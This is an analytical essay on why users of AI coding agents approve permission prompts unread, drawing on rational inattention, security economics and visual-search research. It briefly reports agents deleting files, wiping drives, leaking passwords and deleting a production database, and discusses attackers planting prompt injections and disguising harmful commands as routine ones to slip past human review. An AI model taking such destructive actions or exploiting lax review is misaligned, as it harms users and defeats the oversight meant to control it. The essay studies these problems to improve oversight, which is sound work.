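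Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supply the missing condition. To apply it to approval prompts, start with a user who approves everything and ask what denial would gain in each case. Denying a harmful request gains L, and denying a harmless one loses K. The user should never deny if the average of e^(gain/λ) over the two cases is no greater than 1:

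p·e^(L/λ) + (1 − p)·e^(−K/λ) ≤ 1

Moving the terms without p to the right gives

p·[e^(L/λ) − e^(−K/λ)] ≤ 1 − e^(−K/λ)

Multiplying both sides by e^(K/λ) and solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≤ (e^(K/λ) − 1) / (e^((K+L)/λ) − 1)

At or below this base rate, the user reads nothing and approves everything. Information that could never lead to a denial would be wasted.

If K is $2 and L is $200, the threshold is 0.0408/55.8, or about 0.0007, at a price of $50 per nat. At $100 per nat, it is 0.0202/6.54, or about 0.003. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a user should therefore give requests some attention at $50 per nat but none at $100.

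Even the user who pays $50 should look only briefly at each request. That user denies 0.7% of requests, catches 27% of the harmful ones and spends about 4 cents' worth of attention per request. Removing all uncertainty about a request would cost $0.40, about the same as the 15-second reading, which is more than it could save because the expected harm is only $0.20.

Applying the same condition to a user who denies everything gives an upper limit. At $50 per nat, if more than about 4% of requests are harmful, the user should deny them without reading. Reading is worthwhile only between the two limits, where the user is unsure enough for information to change the decision. As information becomes very expensive, both limits approach K/(K + L), here about 1%, which is where someone with no evidence would switch from approving to denying. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs*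 (2021) finds a similar cut-off for a broader family of information costs, in a choice between two actions with symmetric payoffs. People stop considering one of the actions sooner when attention is more expensive.

Rational inattention uses entropy to measure how much attention a check takes. By this measure, checking for rare events takes little attention, because a request that is almost certainly harmless has little uncertainty to remove. But a shell command takes just as long to read when harm is rare as when it is common. A model in which reading takes a fixed effort is therefore probably more realistic for a single prompt, while rational inattention better describes how users divide their attention across a day's prompts.

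Laboratory evidence supports the general idea more than this particular measure. According to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), Caplin and Dean worked out in 2015 which patterns of choice are consistent with optimal learning under some information cost. Without assuming a specific formula for that cost, Dean and Neligh found in 2023 that people's choices in experiments were broadly consistent with optimal learning.

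### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Security experts often describe users who ignore warnings as lazy or ignorant. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that these users are behaving rationally. The argument has five premises:

1. Following security advice takes effort from every user, often every day, and that effort has a price. Herley values an hour of time for the 180 million American adults then online at $2.6 billion, using twice the minimum wage.
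2. Advice can save no more than the harm it addresses, and that harm falls on few people. Phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords, caught about 0.37% of users a year.
3. Victims often don't bear the whole loss. Banks generally refunded stolen money, and American rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the theft within two days.
4. Advice removes only part of the risk. A strong password is no help against malicious software that records keystrokes, and someone who can read web addresses will spot some fake sites but can never be sure that a site is genuine.
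5. Users weigh these costs and benefits, if only implicitly, and reject advice that costs them more than it saves.

It follows from these premises that users will reject much security advice, and will be right to.

Herley's main example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. If each victim spends 10 hours sorting out the damage, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as much. The minute a day is Herley's assumption, but the conclusion barely depends on it, because even advice that eliminated phishing would have to take less than half a second a day to be worthwhile.

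Browser warnings about security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, are a more extreme case. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms, which suggests that users lost nothing by ignoring them.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Herley infers from users ignoring advice that they have weighed it up, and says they understand the risks better than the experts do. But people who ignored advice out of habit, or because they didn't understand it, would behave the same way. The arithmetic shows that ignoring the advice was a good policy, whatever the users' reasons. Herley doesn't encourage people to ignore advice, and accepts that much of it would help if following it took no effort.

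The argument looks strong at first when applied to approval prompts. A developer who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts reads for 50 minutes a day, which costs $83. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and approving a harmful one costs $200, the total harm from those requests averages $40 a day, so reading them all would cost about twice as much as the harm it could prevent.

The comparison with phishing is imperfect, though, because harm is far more frequent here and developers have no bank to refund them. At the assumed base rate, this developer gets one harmful request a week, while fewer than 1 in 250 of Herley's users fell for phishing in a year. Of the filesystem incidents with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% caused permanent loss. Whether unread approval is rational therefore depends on the actual numbers, and the main objections to it concern those numbers.

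### Unknown base rates and extreme losses

A user who doesn't know the base rate can still decide whether to read a request, and uncertainty about the rate doesn't by itself favour either choice. The user needs only the overall probability that the request is harmful, which is the average of the possible base rates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a user thinks that the rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, with equal probability. The average is about 1 in 200, which is above the break-even point of 1 in 250 at an L of $200, so the user should read. If the user gives the higher rate only a 10% chance, the average is about 1 in 900, and the user should approve without reading.

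It is a better argument for finding out how often requests are harmful, but that is hard for individual users to do. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a user would have to check about 3,000 requests and find none harmful. The developer with 1,000 prompts a week would have to read every prompt for three weeks, at a cost of $1,250, even if they never misjudged one.

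Users who stop reading learn only from damage they notice. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people rarely report damage they haven't seen. The company that makes the agent sees far more requests than any one user and could measure the rate much more easily.

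The size of the loss is similarly hard to judge, because the average can depend on disasters that most users never see. Suppose that 99 out of 100 harmful approvals cost $200 and the hundredth costs $100,000. The average loss is then about $1,200, which makes reading worth $0.72 per request, more than it costs, even though the typical loss is only $200. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would meet one such disaster in every 100,000 prompts, or about once in two years at 200 prompts a working day. Someone who judged the danger from a few months' experience would probably estimate it to be well below the break-even point.

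Herley warns against quoting the worst case, as security experts tend to do. If only a small share of people fall victim, the worst case is many times greater than the average harm. The correct figure is the average, with extreme losses weighted by their probability. For a loss that would bankrupt a small firm, even this average understates the case for reading, because the firm can't make up for one ruinous loss with savings on thousands of other requests.

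### Losses that fall on other people

Whether reading a request is worthwhile depends on whose losses count, as does the best cut-off. Suppose a harmful approval costs the company $2,000 in total, of which the developer bears $200. Reading a request costs 42 cents and is worth 6 cents to the developer, so it is rational for the developer to approve without reading. But reading is worth $1.37 to the company as a whole, so the unread approval leaves the company worse off.

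This objection limits the conclusion without refuting it, because approving without reading can be best for the user even when it isn't best for everyone affected. In Herley's phishing example, following the advice wasn't worthwhile for users alone or for everyone combined. Herley estimated direct losses from phishing in the United States at $60 million a year, including the banks' share, while a minute a day of every user's time would have cost $15.9 billion. Approval prompts don't have such a large gap between the cost of checking and the losses it could prevent, so whether reading them is worthwhile can depend on who bears the loss.

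Employers can make reading more worthwhile for reviewers by paying for it, since reviewers then no longer bear r themselves. This works only if employers also allow time for reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything."

### Attackers who respond to lax review

The calculations treat the base rate as fixed, but attackers may send more harmful requests when they know nobody reads them. Game theorists call this an inspection game. One side chooses how often to inspect, the other chooses how often to break the rules, and each side's best choice depends on the other's.

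Suppose an attacker gains G if the user approves a planted request and loses C if the user denies it, perhaps because the denial exposes the attack. The user reads a share s of all requests and, when reading, catches a share H of the harmful ones. The attacker therefore fails with probability sH, and attacking pays as long as

sH < G/(G + C)

If users read nothing, attacking is worthwhile, and the base rate of attacks rises until reading becomes worthwhile. Reading everything may deter attackers, and then reading is no longer worthwhile. Since neither situation is stable, the equilibrium lies between them. Users read just often enough that attackers are indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and attacks are just common enough that users are indifferent between reading and approving without reading.

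With an L of $200, the base rate would settle at the break-even point of about 1 in 250, four times the rate assumed above. If an attacker gains $100 from a successful attack and loses $150 on a failed one, users would have to stop 40% of attacks to remove the expected profit. At that base rate, users catch 71% of the harmful requests they read, so they would have to read about 57% of their prompts. Approving everything unread would stop being rational once attackers noticed and attacked more often.

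How far this applies depends on the source of the harm. Most of the cases Zhong and colleagues collected involve agent mistakes. The model took a wrong action in 130 of their 290 reports, while prompt injection played a part in 21. A user who stops reading doesn't make an agent more likely to delete the wrong folder by mistake.

An attacker who plants instructions on a public web page may reach thousands of agents and lose almost nothing when one user denies a request. If C is close to 0, only near-perfect detection would deter the attacker. Attackers respond to what users do in general, so one careful user hardly affects the rate of attacks. Each user can therefore rationally leave the reading to others, but when they all do this, they all face more attacks.

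Attackers have adapted to warnings before. Herley found that phishing sites almost never used security certificates, because a site without one triggered no certificate warning. An attacker facing approval prompts could similarly hide the harm behind a routine command, which would lower the user's d′ instead of raising the base rate. More reading would then achieve little.

### A rule for all prompts

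Approving one request unread differs from telling the agent to stop asking. Most coding agents let users do either. An allow-rule approves every future command that matches a pattern, and a bypass mode approves everything. A user who approves an ordinary-looking request without reading it may still stop at the next one if it begins with `rm`, but in bypass mode that user would never see the next request.

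In the earlier example, reading the 50 risky-looking requests produced a net gain of $100 per 1,000 prompts, or 10 cents a prompt. A user who bypasses all prompts gives up that gain but avoids 1,000 interruptions. At $100 an hour, 10 cents is worth 3.6 seconds of the user's time. If each interruption takes longer than that, including the time needed to resume work, bypassing the prompts is better than glancing at every one.

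A narrow allow-rule can do better than either. If the rule covers the 950 routine requests and the agent still asks about the other 50, the user keeps the $100 and avoids most of the interruptions. Taking five minutes to write a careful rule costs $8.33, or less than a cent for each of 1,000 prompts.

It is hard to write a rule that stays narrow. A rule that allows any Python command lets the agent run any program it can write in Python, including one that deletes files. Rules also outlast the task the user made them for. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it again. They attribute a well-known accident in July 2025 to overly broad access. An agent made by Replit, an online programming company, deleted a production database because its settings let it write to live systems during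 development work.

People may also avoid making the decision in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules. The rules stopped less of the agent's overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they were prompted to decide later. When the overreach came up, they explicitly approved most of it.

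### What users choose

Many users have opted out of at least some prompts. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

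Few of these rules are narrow. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow a programming language such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all users, almost everyone who has written a rule has written one that lets the agent do practically anything.

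That would be hard to justify as a way of skipping only the routine requests. It may still be reasonable for someone whose agent runs in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, where L is small. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish these users from those who have given an agent unrestricted access to their main computer.

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers.

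| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

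These answers fit the reading condition fairly well. People say they concentrate on requests where harm is more likely or more serious, and relax where the damage would be contained. But these are self-reports from volunteers found through professional contacts and online forums, so they probably overstate the share who read carefully. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

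The interviews suggest that some people approve without reading because they are tired or in a hurry, not because they have judged the risk. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants.

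Approving without reading because of fatigue or hurry can be partly rational, since reading takes more effort when people are tired and the time it takes matters more when they are rushed. Familiarity is harder to classify. A long run of harmless requests is some evidence that the next one is harmless too, so reading less can be sensible. But it can also be habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, which would continue even if the requests became more dangerous. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the base rate of harmful requests or the stakes and see whether people start reading again.

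The incident reports show what can happen when nobody reads an agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Of these 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's work.

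User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched on what developers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. The two groups overlap. Some of the damage across the whole collection was severe, including wiped drives, erased home directories and leaked passwords.

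These reports can't show whether automatic approval was worth the risk, because they include only cases in which something went wrong or could have. They leave out the sessions in which approving without reading saved time and did no damage. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but the two figures cover different products and periods, so the similarity means little. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many actions agents took with and without review, and how much damage each group of actions caused.

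## Why people miss rare targets

Users who read their prompts can still miss harmful requests because those requests are rare. Most of the evidence for this low-prevalence effect comes from visual search experiments, in which people search pictures for a certain kind of object and report whether it is present or absent. Reporting "absent" corresponds to approving a request, and reporting "present" to denying it.

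### Tools in cluttered pictures

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage, made of overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures contained one, they missed 30% and took much less time to report that there was no tool.

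Wolfe and colleagues suggested that each correct "absent" response leads people to end the next search a little sooner. After a long run of pictures without tools, people stop searching in less time than it usually takes to find one.

The miss rate alone can't show whether people lost sensitivity or only became more conservative, so we also need the false alarm rate. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports both rates for a similar task. Ten people looked for tools among 3 to 18 separate objects and got no feedback on their answers. The last two columns are calculated from the group's average rates.

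| Pictures with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

The miss rate tripled while d′ stayed the same, so people could tell tools from other objects as well as before but were much less willing to report one. The threshold, β, rose about 19-fold between the first row and the last, while the change in base rate alone would justify a 49-fold rise. The d′ values are probably closer together than the data warrant, because each false-alarm rate comes from only about four to seven false alarms.

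### When to stop looking

When targets are rare, people also search for less time, which a single criterion doesn't explain. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, gradually varied the share of pictures with a target between all and none over hundreds of trials. People's criterion and the time they took to report "absent" changed with that share, but their sensitivity and the time they took to find a target did not.

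Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that people use two thresholds. One is how much evidence they need before they call an object a target. The other, the quitting threshold, determines how long they search before they report "absent". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

People can miss many more targets if they stop searching slightly early. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets when they look at the whole picture. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere, they will miss 30% when they look at only three quarters of it. Eye tracking suggests that most misses happen because people never look at the target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which targets appeared in 10% of pictures. In 76% of misses, people had never looked at the target.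 In the rest, they had looked straight at it but failed to recognise or report it.

People who search for longer find more targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students, who looked for a letter T among 23 similar shapes. When 10% of displays contained a T, accuracy correlated at 0.79 with the time students took to report "absent". That fits the idea of a quitting threshold, although more motivated students might both search for longer and look more carefully. People can differ greatly. In an earlier experiment with 40 people that Peltier and Becker cite, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

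At an approval prompt, the quitting threshold determines how much of the request the user reads. A long file edit is like a cluttered picture because one dangerous line may sit among hundreds of ordinary ones, and a user who skims only the first screen will miss anything after it. In the extreme case, the user approves the request without looking at any of it.

The two thresholds cause different kinds of misses. Users who demand more evidence before denying a request will mostly let through ambiguous requests, but will still stop a command that plainly wipes a disk. Users who don't read the requests will approve both. The two causes are hard to tell apart in usage data. Suppose the reviewer from the first worked example starts to approve some requests unread, but judges the others as before.

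| Share of requests read | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Half | 40% | 2.5% | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| A fifth | 16% | 1% | 1.33 | 1.66 |

The reviewer had only stopped reading some of the requests, but an investigator who saw just these rates would conclude that the reviewer had become less skilled and more conservative.

When tools were rare in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, hits fell by 23% and false alarms fell by more than 90%. If people had only ignored about a quarter of the pictures, both would have fallen by about a quarter, so they must also have become more reluctant to report a tool.

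Some of that reluctance may come from guessing. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, distinguish decisions based on what people see in a picture from those based on how common targets have been. Someone who is unsure whether a picture contains a target may report one because most pictures have had one. An approver who stops reading halfway and guesses from experience will nearly always guess that the request is harmless.

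### Pressing the usual key

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many people had noticed the rare tools but pressed the wrong key. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, people are ready to press "absent" and may do so before they can stop themselves.

To test this, the researchers let ten other people reverse their last answer by pressing the Escape key during the next picture. Before corrections, these people missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools as the tools became rarer, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between the three base rates were not statistically significant. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections. The first group also seemed to notice some of its errors, since people slowed down by 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, even though nobody had told them they had missed it.

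Later experiments didn't confirm that hasty key presses explain the whole effect. Peltier and Becker cite two studies in which people could correct their answers but still missed more targets when the targets were rare, and Mitroff's later work also found a low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explain errors in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They thought the explanation was more relevant to airport screening, where inspections take 3 to 5 seconds.

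A user who answers a stream of similar prompts with the same key could easily make such errors. But a correction at the next prompt might come too late, because the agent may already have deleted the files or sent the message.

### Thinking about something else

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people miss rare targets because their attention drifts. It analysed data from 60 people who looked for a T among Ls in an online task without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else.

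People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and this increase was larger when targets were rare. On displays that contained a target, people in the low-prevalence group also reported more mind wandering. When Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of these answers, the model that best predicted accuracy included mind wandering but not prevalence. By one measure, the data supported it about 8 to 10 times as strongly as models that included both.

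The title overstates this evidence. In the model with both factors, prevalence still had a clear effect of its own on misses. The best-fitting model also contained no link from prevalence to mind wandering, so it doesn't explain how rare targets would make the mind wander. Nor can mind wandering be the reason people give up early, because they took slightly longer to report "absent" when their minds had wandered, whereas rarity makes them report it faster. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the low-prevalence effect. They suspect that their questions reduced mind wandering by drawing people back to the task, in which case they have underestimated its influence.

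Approvers have more reason than these volunteers did to think about something else. Many developers use an agent so they can work on another task while it runs, and the approval prompt interrupts that task.

### Things that never get a closer look

If people miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching early, the effect should shrink when they cannot stop early. Becker and colleagues tested this with letters that drifted across a screen for 24 minutes. New letters kept appearing as old ones left, and people pressed a key only when they saw a target. Another group searched still displays, each shown for six seconds regardless of their answer. After exclusions, the two groups together had 193 people.

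People found 48.4% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of the displays or equivalent six-second periods, and 43.5% when they appeared in 10%. The drop was about the same for moving and still letters. In a second experiment, 115 people each looked for two letters at once. A target appeared half of the time overall, but one letter appeared four times as often as the other. People found 41.4% of the common targets and 36.8% of the rare ones, again with no clear difference between moving and still displays.

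Becker and colleagues explain this with an activation threshold. They propose that people first scan the whole display roughly, and that each item gets a level of activation based on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. People then look closely only at items above the threshold. When targets are rare the threshold rises, so people examine fewer items, whether or not they can end the search.

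The evidence for this account is indirect. The effects were only about five percentage points, so a modest difference between moving and still displays could have gone undetected. People took part online without eye tracking, and some may have quit searching the moving display by looking away. In older experiments on long monitoring tasks, people also missed signals more often when the signals were rarer, even though they could not end a trial early.

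The activation threshold is perhaps the closest match to how people handle prompts. A user applies a similar filter when they glance at a command's name to decide whether to read the rest. If harmful requests are rare enough, the user may not read on even after seeing `git push`. They would then miss a harmful command without having judged its contents.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues combined the results of 29 publications on visual search. They analysed 62 effects, each comparing a low base rate of targets (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%). They measured each effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. They subtracted the score at the low base rate from the score at the medium one, so a negative value means the score was higher when targets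 were rare.

| Measure | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The shift in criterion is very large. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets is more conservative than about 96% of people searching for common ones. Sensitivity did not change reliably, but a single study could find a change in either direction (last column).

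Caruso and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that made the shift larger or smaller. The type of image and the time limit made no reliable difference, though there were too few data to compare searches for simple shapes with the others. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, that trained screeners miss rare targets. These results give little reason to expect experienced programmers to be immune to the effect, though experience may still raise their sensitivity, which is separate from the shift.

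Only two features had a statistically significant effect. The criterion shifted more when the two base rates were further apart, by about 0.05 in g for each percentage point. It also shifted more in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. That difference was 0.97, but its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the effect could be very small or very large. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such tests, of which about one would be significant by chance alone. The evidence for feedback therefore depends heavily on experiments that directly compared conditions with and without it.

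The average shift of 1.80 may also be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, as we would expect if small studies with weak results often went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a likelier explanation, and doubt that missing studies would overturn the result. But fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria had enough data to include.

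Few of the experiments used base rates below 1%, and most of the low rates were between 2% and 5%. The trend can't simply be extended to approval prompts, because the predicted shift depends on whether base rates are measured in percentage points or odds. In percentage points, going from 1% to 0.1% is a tiny step, and the trend in the meta-analysis would add only about 0.05 to the shift. If people instead respond to the odds, which the formula for β* uses, the total change from a base rate of 50% is 1.5 times as large at 0.1% as at 1%.

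### Some kinds of harm are rarer still

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much lower rates by analysing millions of searches in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, of which 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found only 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Becker and colleagues report that the hit rate in these data followed the logarithm of prevalence, which suggests that each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the hit rate, even below 1%.

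The assumed base rate of harmful requests, 0.1%, is in the range where players missed most items. But the game's figures are for individual kinds of item, and each kind of harmful request is rarer than 0.1%. A user may have to recognise requests that would delete a database, leak a password, push to the wrong server or install a malicious package. If there were ten equally common kinds of harm, each would make up 1 request in 10,000, and a developer with 1,000 prompts a week would see each kind about once every ten weeks.

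People seem to adjust to how often they see each kind of target, as well as to how often they see any target. Mitroff drew that conclusion from the game, and Becker and colleagues' second experiment also suggests it, because people missed the rare letter more often even though half of the displays contained a target. About 0.5% of mammography cases involve cancer, but architectural distortion, one possible sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. A radiologist could therefore be well practised at finding tumours in general and still miss that sign.

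The luggage game may overstate how often approvers miss rare harms. Players had to find items on a list, but an approver can object to anything that looks wrong, including a kind of harm they have never seen. The very rare items may also have been harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity, which the game's figures alone can't rule out.

### When people widen a rare category

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to sort coloured dots, faces and proposals for scientific experiments into categories. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous faces threatening, and they did the same with unethical proposals. They needed less evidence to report a target as it became rarer.

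The equivalent for an approver would be to grow suspicious of ordinary requests because harmful ones had become rare. A user who rarely saw a dangerous deletion might start to object to commands that delete old build files. The user would then miss fewer harmful actions but deny more harmless ones.

Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feedback determines which way the criterion moves. In their experiments, as summarised by Caruso and colleagues, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to report a target as targets grew rarer, while people who got no feedback widened the category of what they counted as a target. This is possibly because feedback repeatedly confirms that "absent" was the right answer, so people stop expecting targets. Without feedback, people who keep answering "absent" may begin to wonder whether they are overlooking something.

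Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared visual search with and without feedback. With feedback after each answer, 106 people looked for a T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of displays contained a T. They missed more targets and searched for less time when targets were rare. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on their misses or search times, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare. The results come from a conference abstract and compare two separate experiments, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

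More realistic tasks give a similar but weaker pattern. The table lists experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe.

| Task | With feedback, when targets are rare | Without feedback, when targets are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting road hazards in moving scenes | More conservative | No reliable widening |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells | More conservative, for novices and experts | No significant shift |
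| Matching unfamiliar faces | More misses | No low-prevalence effect |
| Classifying skin lesions | More conservative | Slight widening |

In most of these tasks, withholding feedback removed the bias towards "absent" without creating a reliable bias in the other direction.

Feedback isn't always necessary for the low-prevalence effect, though. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and misses still rose from 10% to 31% when tools were rare. They did tell people before each set of pictures whether tools would be common or rare, which made feedback unnecessary for learning the base rate. But Becker and colleagues and Dewis and colleagues also gave no feedback, and both found more misses when targets were rare. People's beliefs about the base rate may therefore matter more than whether they get feedback. Studies of false feedback support this explanation. When researchers exaggerated how many targets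 people were missing, people reported more targets, and in one mammography task they became too ready to report cancer.

### What an approver learns from each answer

Approval prompts don't fully match either group of experiments. Nobody tells the user whether each decision was correct, but the decision does have a consequence, which depends more on whether the user approved the request than on whether the request was harmful.

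| Request and decision | What usually happens immediately | What the user may learn later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, approved | The agent continues | Usually nothing |
| Harmful, approved | The agent continues, sometimes with visible damage | That damage occurred, if someone notices it |
| Harmless, denied | The agent stops, explains or tries another way | That the request was fine |
| Harmful, denied | The agent stops, explains or tries another way | Seldom what the denial prevented |

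After an approval, the agent continues and often reports that the step succeeded. A user could easily take this to mean that the action was safe, although the report doesn't show that. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, almost every approval is followed by no harm. A user who treats this as confirmation gets much the same feedback as a volunteer who is repeatedly told that "absent" was correct.

Some harmful approvals seem harmless because the person who gave them doesn't notice the damage. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts is for a harmful action, and a developer who gets 1,000 prompts a week approves them all but notices only half of the resulting damage. They will notice one harmful approval every two weeks on average, so the base rate will seem to be 1 in 2,000. In a laboratory experiment with feedback, people would learn about every miss.

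People may also learn less from a harm when they discover it late. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given only at the end of a block of trials. They suggest that the low-prevalence effect might depend on implicit learning, which happens without a deliberate strategy and which earlier research found to suffer when feedback is delayed. This idea is tentative because all six estimates for end-of-block feedback came from a single publication. If it is right, seeing the agent continue smoothly after each approval would influence users more than discovering a leaked password a week later.

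Users also get one-sided feedback when they deny requests. They must deal with the interruption immediately, whether or not the denial was justified. The agent's explanation may show that a denied request was harmless, but a user who blocks a harmful action may never find out what it would have done, so correct denials bring little reward.

Together, these consequences should produce a conservative shift, with users approving more requests and missing more harmful ones as they gain experience. Some programmers told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful, and Anthropic's approval rate rose during 2026. Both findings fit this prediction, but neither is strong evidence for it, because users may have learned correctly that most requests are harmless, and the agents or the prompts may have changed.

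### From pictures to commands

The prediction could still be wrong, because the laboratory tasks with the most evidence, such as looking for a T among Ls, are not the ones most like approval prompts. That search involves many items and one exact target, whereas an approver often sees a single short command and has to decide whether it counts as harmful at all. This is more like judging whether a proposed experiment is unethical, and people who did that task without feedback widened their category of what was unethical. Approvers might likewise widen their category of what is harmful if, when an agent continues without visible problems, they treat that as no information rather than as confirmation that they were right to approve.

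Some differences make the low-prevalence effect more likely at approval prompts. Volunteers in a search experiment have nothing else to do, while an approver wants the agent to finish its work and can let it continue with one key press. Widening a category also requires looking at ambiguous cases and reconsidering them, which an approver who has stopped reading can't do.

Other differences make users less likely to miss a harmful command. A volunteer loses little by missing a letter, while a developer who once lost a database may remain wary for months. Unlike someone searching a picture, a programmer can also look up what a command does or ask the agent to explain it, and may come to recognise a dangerous pattern after a single example.

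It is therefore reasonable to guess that users who get no warning of harm and see their work continue after almost every approval shift in the same direction, but the size of the shift is unknown. The −1.80 figure comes from tasks with pictures, mostly with base rates at least 20 times higher than the 1 in 1,000 assumed here, and it can't be converted into a miss rate for commands. To measure the shift, researchers would have to plant harmful requests at different rates, vary what users learn after each decision, and count needless denials as well as misses.

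## How detection falls over a session

When people monitor for rare events, they tend to detect fewer of them as the task goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. If it affects people who review agent actions, they are more likely to approve a harmful request late in a session than the same request near the start.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mackworth recreated the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported its rare double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

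Mackworth, who published the first results in 1948, also tested ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

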